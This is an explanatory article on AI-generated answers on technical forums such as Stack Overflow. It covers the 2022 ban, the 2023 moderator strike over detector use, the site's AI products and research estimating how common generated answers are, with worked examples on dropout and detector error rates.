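# Machine-generated answers on technical forums and learners' understanding of machine learning

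## What is a machine-generated forum answer, and when does an answer explain?

A machine-generated forum answer, or generated answer, is an answer on a public question-and-answer site written wholly or mostly by a language model. People began pasting such answers into programming and machine learning forums soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Stack Overflow, the best known of these forums, banned them within a week because so many were wrong. Another concern, which is harder to settle, is that people who learn from generated answers might become able to run a technique without understanding it, because many of these answers read well but leave out why the technique works. This concern extends to alignment techniques, which developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains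 a model towards outputs that people rate more highly.

### How the sites work

Stack Overflow, which Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky founded in 2008, set the pattern for other technical forums. A user posts a question, usually with some code, and other users post answers beneath it. Readers vote answers up or down, and the votes help determine their order on the page. The asker can mark one answer as accepted, meaning that it solved the problem. Users can also comment on and edit one another's posts. By June 2025 the site held over 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

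Votes also feed a points system. An upvote on an answer earns its writer ten points of reputation. *What is reputation?*, a help page for Stack Overflow's private edition, calls reputation "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". Points unlock privileges, and users at the top levels have many of the same tools as the moderators, who are volunteers on the public sites. Voting was long one of these privileges, requiring 15 points to vote up and 125 to vote down, until Stack Overflow (2025) introduced "free votes" for newcomers.

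Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*, describe voting as a form of peer review, meant to raise the most accurate and helpful answers. The review is loose, because acceptance records only the judgement of the asker, who did not know the answer to begin with, and other readers sometimes disagree. The site gives a "Populist" badge to a user whose answer gets more than double the score of an accepted answer that itself scores above 10. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 21 people earned one in February 2026, some for replacing an outdated solution. That month the site also began letting all users ask questions that seek opinions or experience and have no single right answer, which it used to close.

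Most of the value of a technical forum lies in its archive. *Stack Overflow Culture* (Skeet, 2018) quotes the site's aim of building "a library of detailed answers to every question about programming". Most readers of that library come from search engines, and many never join. In *What is Stack Overflow's goal?*, jlericson (2014) reports that about half of the programmers he or she knew had never created an account. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a large audience reads answers and cannot vote on them. A bad answer can therefore mislead people, and a correction can help them, long after the asker has moved on.

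People ask questions about machine learning on Stack Overflow and three other sites in the Stack Exchange network: Cross Validated (which covers statistics), Data Science, and Artificial Intelligence. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, have their own forums, and Reddit has several machine learning communities.

### Generated answers and chat answers

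A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, first on predicting the next token in an enormous body of text and then, usually, on human judgements of which answers are better. Figl and colleagues note that Stack Overflow posts were a major source of the training text.

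Given the unfinished sentence "dropout is off during", a good model puts most of its probability on "evaluation". But "training" would be equally grammatical, and no step in the token-by-token procedure runs a network with dropout to check which is true. Many current systems also search the web or execute code before they reply, which catches some of the mistakes that token-by-token generation alone would miss.

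A chat answer is an answer that a model gives one person privately. Its wording may be the same as that of a machine-generated forum answer. Once somebody pastes it under a question on Stack Overflow, it collects votes, comments and edits, which readers can see beside it years later. In a private chat, nobody else can catch a mistake that the person misses.

The distinction between chat answers and posted answers affects how to read the research. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT and compared its replies with the answers that the askers had accepted. About half of the replies contained something incorrect, but these were chat answers. No forum user had chosen to post them, tried the code or voted on them. The error rate of the generated answers that people post could be higher or lower, depending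 on how much the posters check them.

Some cases are borderline. A person who writes an answer and has a model tidy the English has not posted a generated answer, since the substance and most of the wording are their own. AI Assist, a tool on Stack Overflow's site, gives its answers in chat, but it draws first on answers the community has verified and uses a language model to fill the gaps, according to a guide for students (Stack Overflow, 2025). Users can still vote on and correct the posts it draws on, but the summary goes only to the person who asked. The company describes Stack Overflow for Agents, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), as a knowledge exchange where AI agents share and verify solutions. Its intended readers are also programs, so it has little bearing on what human learners understand.

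### Fluent, correct and explanatory

An answer can be fluent, correct or explanatory, and people often confuse these properties. A fluent answer is well written and sounds confident. A correct answer contains true claims and advice that works in the asker's case. An explanatory answer gives the reason something happens, so the reader can predict what would happen if the situation changed.

None of the three properties guarantees another. Ten lines of working code with no comment are correct but explain nothing. A clumsy one-line reply can name the mechanism. An answer can also give a false mechanism, which will lead the reader to make false predictions, though those predictions give the reader a chance to discover the error. Fluency is the easiest property to see, and it can hide the lack of the other two. Programmers who had preferred an incorrect ChatGPT answer told Kabir and colleagues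 in interviews that they did so because it was comprehensive and articulate.

Human answers can also fail to explain, and did so long before 2022. Figl and colleagues review earlier studies, which found that many code snippets on Stack Overflow were hard to understand, that developers often chose snippets by their score and accepted mark without considering security, and that software had more bugs on average after its developers reused snippets from the site. In their own experiment, 91 participants rated snippets on an imitation of the site. Participants found commented code more helpful than bare code, and novices preferred a block of comments to comments scattered through the code. An answer's score and position on the page made no significant difference. The participants rated how helpful the code seemed, but nobody tested whether they understood it better.

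### A worked example: dropout

Suppose a learner trains a neural network to sort images and sees 86 percent accuracy on the training images and 91 percent on the validation images, which the learner held back from training. This looks backwards, because the network has had the chance to fit its training data and ought to do better on it. The learner asks on a forum why validation accuracy is higher, and gets three replies.

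One reply lists eight possible causes: dropout, the way the software averages accuracy over a training pass, distorted copies of the training images, an easier validation set, a validation set too small to trust, duplicate images in both sets, layers that behave differently in training, and a bug in the accuracy calculation. Each can be a real cause, but the reply doesn't explain how to recognise any of them or why to check one before another. The learner has to try them in turn or guess.

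Another confident, well-organised reply attributes the problem to overfitting, in which a network memorises its data, and recommends stronger dropout. The diagnosis is wrong because overfitting normally raises training accuracy above validation accuracy. A learner who follows the advice will widen the gap, and may take this as proof that the overfitting was worse than it looked.

The last reply explains why training accuracy was lower than validation accuracy. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. With a rate p of 0.5, each unit has an even chance of being off. The software typically multiplies the output of the remaining units by 1/(1 − p), here 2, which keeps the average signal the same but leaves it noisy. Training accuracy was therefore measured with about half the units off, while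 validation accuracy was measured with all of them on. The learner can check this explanation by turning dropout off in the finished network and measuring accuracy on the training images again. If accuracy rises to the validation figure or above, dropout is enough to explain the gap. If it stays at 86%, the next thing to check is how the images were divided between training and validation.

This learner can also predict what will happen at other settings: no dropout should remove the gap or reverse it, and more dropout should widen it. Published figures fit. *Accuracy of advanced deep learning with tensorflow and keras*, a study of networks that judge the developmental stage of teeth from dental images, gives accuracy in percent at several dropout rates:

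| Dropout rate | Training | Validation | Validation minus training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.74 | 96.63 | −1.11 |
| 0.5 | 86.45 | 91.42 | +4.97 |
| 0.7 | 78.60 | 90.66 | +12.06 |
| 0.9 | 52.45 | 73.35 | +20.90 |

According to the table, following the confident wrong reply and raising the rate from 0.5 to 0.9 would more than quadruple the gap and lower validation accuracy, which is the number the learner cares about, by 18 points.

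A second cause can produce the same symptom. A comment by Damith Tilakaratne, preserved in *Timeline for Overfitting in neural network* (2017), quotes the help page of Keras, another neural network library, on both causes. Keras turns dropout off for testing, and it also reports training loss (a measure of error) as an average over a whole pass through the data, during which the network is still improving. If accuracy is averaged the same way and rises steadily from 80 to 90 percent during a pass, the software will report about 85 percent for training, while a validation test at the end of the pass uses the network that has reached 90 percent. Measuring the finished network again removes both this effect and that of dropout. To separate the two, the learner can freeze the network and run the training images through it twice, first with dropout on and then with it off.

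In *Dropout Question*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user ran nearly that experiment by accident. The user was classifying MRI scans with very heavy dropout and asked whether it was safe to ignore poor training accuracy when validation looked fine. The user then discovered that the two datasets were the same scans under the same name. The only difference was the command that puts a PyTorch network into evaluation mode, so the mode caused the whole gap in accuracy. A reply that said "it's the dropout" would have been right about the gap but missed the bigger problem that the project had no validation data. The recommended check would have revealed this, because accuracy on the training scans in evaluation mode would have matched the validation figure exactly.

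Real threads on this question are messier than the three invented replies. In *Regularization Dropout Programming Assignment*, on the forum of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, a learner using dropout reported about 92 percent in training and 95 percent in testing, and guessed that the split had been lucky. A reply agreed but offered no way to check. It may well have been right, but that depends on whether the exercise measured training accuracy with dropout on, which the two percentages alone do not show. Matias Valdenegro was more careful in *Training accuracy is lesser than validation accuracy*, a 2017 thread among Keras users. Valdenegro wrote that nobody could say why without the data and the network's settings, and guessed at an uneven split. That guess may have been wrong, but Valdenegro also suggested a way to test it, which was to make several random splits and see whether the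 pattern survived. Another user brought up dropout later that day.

### Difference-in-differences

Whether generated answers and chatbots changed the forums is a separate question from whether any one answer explains. Forum activity rises and falls for many reasons, so a drop after November 2022 does not by itself measure ChatGPT's effect. To estimate that effect, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar, unaffected group.

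Suppose a forum received 1,000 questions a week before a chatbot appeared and 700 afterwards, while a similar forum whose users had no access to the chatbot fell from 800 to 720 over the same period.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected forum | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Comparison forum | 800 | 720 | −80 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −220 |

The comparison forum lost 80 questions a week even though no chatbot affected it. If the affected forum would also have lost 80 without the chatbot, it would have ended at 920, and the chatbot accounts for the remaining 220. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 300 to the chatbot.

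The estimate depends on that "if", which statisticians call the parallel trends assumption. The assumption can take more than one form. The comparison forum lost 10 percent of its questions, so a researcher who expects equal percentage losses would estimate that the affected forum would have had 900 questions without the chatbot, which makes the effect 200. Researchers can't observe the affected forum without the chatbot, so they check whether the two forums had similar trends before it arrived. Similar trends support the assumption but don't prove it.

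Two things can make the estimate wrong even when the earlier trends match. First, the event may also affect the comparison group. If some of the 80 missing questions also went to a chatbot, the true effect is larger than 220. Second, something else may happen to one group at the same time, and the estimate will then include both effects. Stack Overflow's ban followed ChatGPT's release by a few days, so a change there in December 2022 could come from the chatbot, the ban, or both.

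## Why did the sites ban generated answers, and how have the rules changed?

On December 5, 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. The volunteer moderators called the ban temporary. Users were flooding the site with ChatGPT's answers, which the moderators said had "a high rate of being incorrect" (techyes, *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow*, 2022). The answers looked right, and users could post them much faster than volunteers could check them.

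Stack Overflow has always had wrong answers, and readers have always voted them down, but ChatGPT made wrong answers much faster to post than to check. Suppose a user takes two minutes to copy a question into ChatGPT and paste the reply back, and an expert takes fifteen minutes to run the code and find the mistake. An hour of pasting then creates seven and a half hours of checking. Readers can often dismiss a careless human answer at a glance because it looks careless, but they have to test a fluent one. Those who vote without testing it may push it up the page.

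The points system gave people a reason to post generated answers. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that many newcomers pasted them in with little checking to gain reputation quickly. Long-standing contributors described this as spam.

Stack Overflow also published a document with further reasons, which the technology news site Techzine summarises: readers expect answers from people, AI cannot reliably cite its sources, and anyone who wants an AI answer can get one elsewhere and has probably already tried. Better models weaken the objection about errors but not this last one, because even a model that was always right would only give readers what they could get from a chatbot.

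The ban was popular, and its announcement reached a net score of 5,249 upvotes. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the highest score ever on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's policy site. The ban covered only Stack Overflow. The Stack Exchange network never had a common ban, and each site discussed the matter for itself, according to a member of the Python programming language's forum in the thread *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*. By April 2023, eighteen communities on the network had announced bans.

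### The order of May 2023

Moderators must be able to recognize generated answers for a ban to save them the work of checking each one. By the spring of 2023, Stack Exchange Inc., which runs the network, had concluded that moderators could not do this. On May 29 it privately told them to stop suspending users over generated content and to stop relying on detectors, programs that estimate the likelihood that a language model wrote a text. The company published the full order in July (Stack Exchange, 2023).

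The company had tested detectors on posts that predated ChatGPT's release. The detectors labelled 32 percent of these posts as machine-written, give or take 6 points. When two detectors had to agree, the rate fell to 12 percent, give or take 7. When a positive from either one was enough, it rose to around 50 percent. These figures are consistent, since adding the two detectors' 32 percent rates and subtracting the 12 percent of posts that both flagged gives 52 percent.

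All three figures are false positive rates, meaning the share of human posts that a detector flags. A user facing suspension cares more about the share of flagged posts that are human. The company confused the two, writing that half of the posts flagged by either detector could be human. The share of flags that are false also depends on how many of the tested posts are generated. Suppose moderators run two detectors on 1,000 posts, of which 100 are generated, and act only when both agree. With a combined false positive rate of 12 percent, they wrongly flag 108 of the 900 human posts. If they also catch 80 of the generated posts, 57 percent of the flags are false. If they instead test 1,000 posts that already look suspicious, half of which are generated, the same detection rates produce 60 false flags and 400 true ones, so 13 percent of the flags are false.

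A detector's error rate also depends on its cut-off, because a detector typically gives a score and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as positive. The company did not state its cut-off in the order, and a low enough one would give any detector a high error rate.

The company was also worried about bias. It cited research in which detectors misclassified between 45 and 80 percent of writing by non-native English speakers. It then compared each country's share of suspensions for ChatGPT use with its share of activity on the network. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions as their activity would predict, users in Bangladesh 2.7 times, users in India 1.75 times and users in the United States 0.6 times. These differences indicate bias only if people in every country paste in generated answers equally often. A commenter beneath the published order objected that some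 countries might have more ChatGPT enthusiasts, which the company's figures cannot rule out.

The order left moderators with almost no evidence they could use. They could act if the poster admitted using a chatbot without being asked, or if the answer contained an obvious leftover from the chatbot, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff date. They could not act on the timing of a user's answers, a similar structure across them, or their own intuition. Users could therefore avoid suspension for using ChatGPT by not admitting it and removing any obvious leftovers. Moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting poor answers, but that meant judging the quality of each answer, which the ban was meant to spare them.

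### The strike

The company published a milder version on May 30, asking moderators for a "very strict standard of evidence" before they suspended anyone. Moderators who had read the private order knew it went further. On June 5 a group of them stopped work and published an open letter, and other users joined by withholding questions, answers and votes.

Well over 1,100 people had signed the letter by June 9, including more than 100 of the network's 538 official moderators, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, told IT Brew that this was a "small number of moderators (22%)". Mithical, who helped write the letter and moderated the network's Artificial Intelligence site among others, said the signers included most if not all of the most active moderation teams.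 Both can be true, because a fifth of the moderators may do most of the moderating.

Beaudette justified the order by arguing that detectors often accused innocent people and that the network was losing newcomers as a result. The use of detectors had coincided with a sharp rise in suspensions of people who had posted little or nothing before. That rise is weaker evidence for his argument than it seems, because if newcomers were the people pasting in answers to gain reputation, as Wu and colleagues report, even a ban enforced without mistakes would have affected mostly newcomers.

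Moderators replied that the company had tested the wrong thing. On the policy pages of Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators, user162327 said that Stack Overflow's moderators had not used detectors as a primary factor in removing answers. The user added that for most or all of them detectors had played no part, because the tools had been plainly unreliable since about the second week. The company had anticipated a version of this argument, writing in the order that people's sense of what ChatGPT sounds like had developed from the output of bad detectors.

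Neither side could show how often moderators were wrong. To measure that, the company would have needed removed answers whose authorship was known, or at least a test in which moderators judged a mix of known human and known generated posts. Its test on old posts measured the error rate of detectors. If moderators mostly relied on other signs, that rate is weak evidence of how often they were wrong.

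The strikers also objected to how the company had overridden communities' own rules, without consulting them and partly in secret. Mithical said the company had not formally reversed its decision to let sites ban generated answers, but had forbidden moderators to enforce those bans in almost all cases. *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a post on the smaller site Server Fault, concluded that generated answers were now allowed there if they met the usual standards, and that few people would check whether they did because the site had little moderation of any kind.

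Wu and colleagues conclude that AI set off the strike but was not its only cause. They analysed 2,070 messages from Meta Stack Exchange and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many traced their distrust to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator called Monica without warning, and several other moderators resigned in protest. Contributors were also angry that the company had paused its public data dump, the downloadable copy of everything they had written. One former moderator said the same AI problem would probably not have caused a strike in 2015. The researchers recruited partly through a chat server set up for the strike, and the interviews began more than a year after it, so these accounts may favour the strikers and reflect hindsight. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026) also treats the dispute as a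 power struggle between a platform's owner and its communities.

Mithical told IT Brew that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more during the strike. Scholtz and colleagues found that Stack Overflow users and moderators closed fewer questions.

Negotiators reached an agreement on August 2, 2023. Moderators could again remove generated content on the basis of "a single strong indicator of GPT usage, or on several weaker indicators", according to terms quoted by the developer news site DevClass. They did not have to file their reasons for each removal, but they had to be able to give them if staff asked. The company also promised to keep the data dumps available, though it reserved the right to charge language-model developers for access. Days later, Stack Exchange formally withdrew the May order, and Beaudette apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism.

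The list of indicators is secret. The moderators' representatives asked for this because anyone who knew the indicators could edit them out of an answer before posting it. But ordinary users and outside researchers therefore cannot check how accurate the indicators are.

Stack Overflow's ban remained official policy throughout, but moderators could hardly enforce it between the end of May and early August 2023. Mithical's account is more exact on this point than that of Scholtz and colleagues, who write that the company "reversed" the ban.

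### The company's own AI products

While the ban was in force, the company added AI to its own business. In July 2023, during the strike, it announced OverflowAI, a group of AI features for searching its archive and for use in code editors. In May 2024 it agreed to supply OpenAI with Stack Overflow's questions and answers through a paid data service, and to use OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI agreed to credit the site when ChatGPT used the site's content.

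Some contributors tried to delete or deface their old answers in protest, and the company suspended some of these users, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. Scholtz and colleagues show one user replacing a post with a row of the letter h. They also found a spike in edits that moderators reversed around the time of the deal.

In February 2025, Stack Overflow's *Answer Assistant* (2025) described the company's plan to have a model draft answers on Stack Exchange sites that agreed to take part. The drafts would stay hidden until community members had verified and edited them. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* noted that Stack Overflow's own ban was still in place at the time.

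AI Assist, the private chat tool that the company fully released on December 2, 2025, adds nothing to the archive. Stack Overflow (2025) says that users see the sources first, along with a notice that the answer combines human and AI content. If the tool cannot find an exact answer, or users want more detail, it lets them ask the community.

Whether these products are consistent with the ban depends on which reason for the ban one considers. AI Assist fits the ban fairly well. Nobody mistakes its replies for a person's, they collect no votes, and they leave no errors in the archive. It also acts on one of the ban's reasons, since people who want a machine answer can now get one without anybody posting it as their own.

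Answer Assistant is harder to reconcile with the reasons for the ban. It protects readers by hiding drafts until someone has checked them, but it gives more work to reviewers, who were already in short supply. Volunteers can choose when to review a hidden draft, since it can't mislead readers while it waits, but correcting drafts still leaves them less time to answer questions.

The OpenAI deal does not conflict with the ban, because it covers the use of answers after people have written them. If anything, it gives the company a reason to keep the ban. Techzine cites a Rice University study that concluded that models trained on earlier models' output lose quality or variety unless each generation also gets enough fresh human data, so an archive full of pasted ChatGPT answers would presumably be worth less to OpenAI.

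### How contributors responded

Scholtz and colleagues followed the reaction to these plans from April 2023 to July 2025 using netnography, the long-term observation of an online community. They focused on four announcements, all of which ended with more downvotes than upvotes. The last column below shows each announcement's net score divided by its number of views.

| Announcement | Views | Net score | Net downvotes per 100 views |
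|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 developer survey | 13,306 | −131 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT integration | 23,820 | −216 | 0.9 |
| Google partnership | 25,520 | −459 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI partnership | 56,117 | −1,065 | 1.9 |

The OpenAI deal has by far the worst score, but also the most views. Relative to views, readers disliked it about as much as the Google deal, and both about twice as much as the other two announcements. Views are only a rough measure of the audience, since one person can view a page many times and many visitors cannot vote.

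The researchers then read 81 of the 328 posts written in response, choosing those by users with more than 1,000 reputation points. They sorted the complaints into five categories: attribution, compensation, autonomy, trust and representation. Reactions were 98 percent negative on attribution and 99 percent negative on compensation. "We are literally curating Google's data set for free", one contributor wrote, and the comment received a net 107 upvotes. Others wanted a way to keep their answers out of training data. Some respondents thought the company had worded its survey questions to draw out favourable views of AI, which it could then use to justify more AI products.

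These numbers describe a small, committed group. Only about 9 percent of active users have more than 1,000 points, and people who are content with an announcement have little reason to reply to it. Scholtz and colleagues say that the study cannot support causal claims about the whole platform. Its subject is also narrower than the results might suggest, since most of the anger was about the company selling contributors' work without asking or crediting them. Someone could object to that and still think machine answers are good, or welcome Answer Assistant, which was not among the four announcements.

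### Prohibition and disclosure elsewhere

Other forums have had to choose between banning generated answers and requiring labels on them. Codidact, a non-profit question-and-answer site that attracted some Stack Exchange contributors after the 2019 dispute and again after the strike, combines the two. By default, it treats generated content as an abuse of the platform, and its moderators may remove it and issue warnings. However, any community on the site can decide to accept generated answers, as long as posters give proper attribution.

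Members of the Python forum argued over the same choice. In the thread on a community policy, one member wanted a ban because ChatGPT "has no concept of correctness". In a separate post, a member proposed requiring anyone who asks for help with generated code to say where it came from. Experienced users judge a stranger's level from the code and explain accordingly, so a beginner who posts polished generated code may get a reply that assumes knowledge the beginner does not have. In one case the code turned out to be nonsense, and the thread became an argument about AI.

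One member had drafted a policy, but others urged waiting for more discussion, partly because some members opposed any use of language models. Someone else suggested telling newcomers when they join not to post generated content. That person had been alarmed by a new user who challenged the Python trademark based on legal advice from an AI.

Disclosure would serve learners better than an unenforced ban, because a reader who knows that a model wrote an answer can decide to test it before relying on it. But disclosure depends on posters being honest, and those who post generated answers to gain reputation have little reason to label them. The member who proposed disclosure for questions also asked how anyone would enforce a policy on text that is so easily mistaken for human writing.

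## How many forum answers are machine-generated, and what did the bans change?

Nobody knows exactly how many forum answers are machine-generated, because people who paste them in rarely say so. Researchers have estimated the number with detectors, which score answers one at a time, and by tracking words that language models overuse. On Stack Exchange, detectors flagged between 0.3 and 3.6 percent of answers in samples that end by April 2024. Over roughly the same period, the overused words became much more common on some sites and no more common on others. Later estimates, from elsewhere on the web, are higher. The bans appear to have lowered the share of generated answers on the sites that adopted them, but researchers disagree about whether the bans helped those sites.

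### How detectors work and what they miss

Some detectors run the text through a language model, record how probable each token was given the ones before it, and average the logarithms of those probabilities to get a score. Generated text tends to score high because models pick probable tokens, but so does human text in a plain or formulaic style. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and generated text.

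*LLMs Killed Q&A Stars?* (Shin and Son, 2026) tested nine detectors on answers from a Korean forum. The averaging method wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human answers as machine-generated, and the best classifier 1.5 percent. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on examples from the same forum.

Short answers are hard for any detector to classify because they contain little evidence. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), a detector separated generated from human text in Reddit posts but only partly in comments. The study gives no overall share of generated text, even for posts, because the researchers could not assume that their sample of generated text was typical of such text on Reddit. It estimates only whether generated text grew faster in some communities than in others.

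Stack Exchange had worried about bias against non-native English speakers, and detectors may also make more mistakes with autistic writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that, in a test on 59,947 Reddit posts, an older detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been machine-generated.

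### How false flags distort the count

The false flags that made detectors risky for moderators can also inflate counts of generated answers, especially when such answers are rare. If 30 of 1,000 answers are generated, a detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would flag about 46 answers.

| | Generated | Human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 19 | 46 |
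| Not flagged | 3 | 951 | 954 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The detector flags about 46 answers, but only 27 of them are generated. A researcher who treated every flagged answer as generated would report a share of 4.6 percent, when the true share is 3 percent.

The researcher can correct the estimate if the detector's error rates are known. Let *s* be the true share of generated answers, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *e* the share of human answers that it wrongly flags. The flagged share *f* is then *st* + (1 − *s*)*e*, which rearranges to

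*s* = (*f* − *e*) / (*t* − *e*).

In the example, this is (4.64 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 3 percent. The result depends heavily on the false positive rate, *e*. The same 46 flags would give a corrected share of 0.7 percent if the researcher assumed a rate of 4 percent instead of 2, and 4.1 percent if the researcher assumed a rate of 1 percent.

One way to measure *e* is to use text from before ChatGPT's release, as Stack Exchange did in its own test. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) reports a false positive rate of 1.7 percent for its detector on Reddit. From January to November 2022, the detector flagged about 1.3 percent of Reddit text, which is no more than it would flag by mistake if people had written all of it.

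Many widely available detectors do much worse than the one in the example. In a test on equal numbers of human and generated Stack Overflow answers, a commercial detector called GPTZero caught 75 percent of the generated ones, and 84 percent of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged 14.5 percent of the human answers. If only 30 answers in 1,000 were generated, GPTZero would flag about 163, of which 23 would be generated. The share of correct flags would fall from 84 to 14 percent because generated answers would be rarer than in the test.

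### Detector counts on Stack Exchange

In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on about 230,000 Stack Exchange answers from November 30, 2022 to April 8, 2023. They counted an answer as machine-generated if the detector put the likelihood above 90 percent, and 3.6 percent qualified.

This is the share of answers that the detector flagged, so the true share of generated answers could be higher or lower. With the error rates from the invented example, a flag rate of 3.6 percent would mean that 1.8 percent of answers were generated. The researchers also report generated content in the month before ChatGPT's release, and suggest that people were using earlier models such as GPT-3. Some people probably were, but a detector that sometimes flags human text would also have flagged some human answers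 from that month.

In *SOGPTSpotter*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a detector they built specifically for Stack Overflow. A language model writes a reference answer to the question, and a neural network measures how closely the posted answer resembles it. The researchers trained and tested the detector on 6,000 questions, each with one human answer from before ChatGPT and one generated answer. On the tenth of the data held back for testing, it caught 96.7 percent of the generated answers, and 98.6 percent of the answers it flagged were generated. This is the test on which GPTZero did much worse.

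The researchers then ran it on 50,000 randomly chosen Stack Overflow answers posted between November 30, 2022 and April 30, 2024. It flagged 146, or 0.29 percent. They picked 50 of these and replaced the content of each with a note that it was AI-generated and might be misleading. Reviewers on the site accepted 47 of the 50 edits, and those answers were then deleted. Two of the three answers that reviewers kept were under 30 tokens long, and the third was mostly code.

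The 47 acceptances are good evidence that the detector flags answers that experienced users also find suspicious. They are weaker evidence that the answers were machine-generated, because the researchers told reviewers what to think in the note. The researchers could have measured the note's effect by submitting some human-written answers with the same note.

The count of 146 is also hard to reconcile with the laboratory test, whose figures imply that the detector wrongly flags about 1.3 percent of human answers. At that rate it would have flagged more than 600 of the 50,000 answers even if none had been generated. It must wrongly flag far fewer ordinary answers than test answers, and it may also catch fewer generated ones. One possible reason is that the test set contained only polished human answers, each accepted by the asker and with more than five upvotes. The generated answers in the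 test also came from the researchers' own prompts, whereas people on the site may shorten or rewrite a model's reply before they post it. Rewriting makes detection harder. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of generated answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 97.6 to 94.4. On text by Anthropic's Claude 3 model, it fell to 91.2.

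### Counting words instead of answers

Language models use some words much more often than people do, so researchers can look for the influence of models by tracking those words, without judging any single answer. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) took 56 such words, including "delve", "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore", from studies of scientific writing and measured how often they appeared in 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites between January 2019 and March 2024. The study leaves out Stack Overflow because it is so large that it would have dominated the results.

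From the second quarter of 2023, the words were about 14 percent more common than their earlier trend predicted. To check whether this was ordinary drift in the language, Liu drew 1,000 lists of other words that had been equally common before ChatGPT. The list that rose most ended about 7 percent above its trend. Formal words that models do not especially favour, such as "however" and "significant", ended slightly below trend when every site counted equally, so a general turn towards formal writing probably does not explain the rise. "Delve", the word most people associate with ChatGPT, did not rise. "Ensure" accounts for part of the increase, but the rest of the list still rose 10 percent.

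A 14 percent rise in these words does not mean that models wrote 14 percent of the answers. Before ChatGPT, 5.6 percent of answers contained at least one word on the list. If that share also rose by 14 percent, about eight more answers in every 1,000 would contain one. How many generated answers this represents depends on how often a generated answer contains a listed word:

| Share of generated answers with a listed word (invented) | Share of all answers that would be generated |
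|---|---|
| 15% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 1.4% |

Nobody has measured the left-hand column for Stack Exchange, and Liu does not attempt the conversion. Word counts also cannot show whether someone pasted an answer from a model, wrote it and had a model tidy it, or wrote it using words picked up from reading chatbots.

Word counts are better suited to comparing sites, and Liu found large differences. Liu ranked the sites by the share of pre-ChatGPT answers edited within 30 days of posting. On the least edited third of sites, use of the marker words rose about 29 percent relative to comparable ordinary words. It rose about 8 percent on the middle third and did not rise on the most edited third. The largest increases were on small sites for particular products and technologies, such as the shopping software Magento and the cryptocurrency Monero. On Skeptics and Role-playing Games, where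 people edited more than half of the answers, use of the marker words did not change.

Editors removing the models' wording on the heavily edited sites probably does not explain the difference between sites, because the difference was even larger among answers that nobody had edited. It was also related to how often people revised their own answers, and editing by others explained little more. Liu suggests that people who return to improve their answers may have less use for generated text, or that small product forums may have found generated answers more useful and tolerated them more.

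Liu planned to test whether sites with more code had a larger rise, and found the link with editing only when comparing 15 site characteristics. With that many candidates, one may look important by chance, so Liu split the sites into random halves 500 times. Editing was the strongest predictor in the first half 97 percent of the time, and the result nearly always replicated in the other half. However, editing explains only about 18 percent of the variation between sites.

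### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Answers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, He and colleagues | 230,000 on Stack Exchange | Nov 2022 – Apr 2023 | 3.6% flagged |
| Ma, Chen and colleagues | 50,000 on Stack Overflow | Nov 2022 – Apr 2024 | 0.29% flagged |
| Liu | 3.8 million on 170 sites, without Stack Overflow | Jan 2019 – Mar 2024 | Marker words 14% above trend |

The detector counts differ by a factor of twelve, and much of that difference may come from the detectors themselves. A 90 percent likelihood on one detector does not correspond to any fixed similarity score on another. Ma, Chen and colleagues wanted a tool that would not accuse innocent people, so they put correct flags ahead of catching every machine-generated answer, which tends to make a tool undercount.

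The two figures also come from different sites. In the data that Ma, He and colleagues analysed, no site received more than about 525 questions in a week. Stack Overflow has averaged well over 20,000 a week since it opened, so it cannot be among them. The 3.6 percent figure therefore comes from smaller sites, most of which had no ban, and the 0.29 percent from Stack Overflow, which has the best-known ban.

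All three studies also use public data that omit deleted answers. If 40 of 1,000 answers are generated and moderators delete 35 of those 40, a perfect detector will find 5 among the remaining 965. The low figure for Stack Overflow may therefore mean that few people posted generated answers, that moderators removed most of them, or that the detector missed them.

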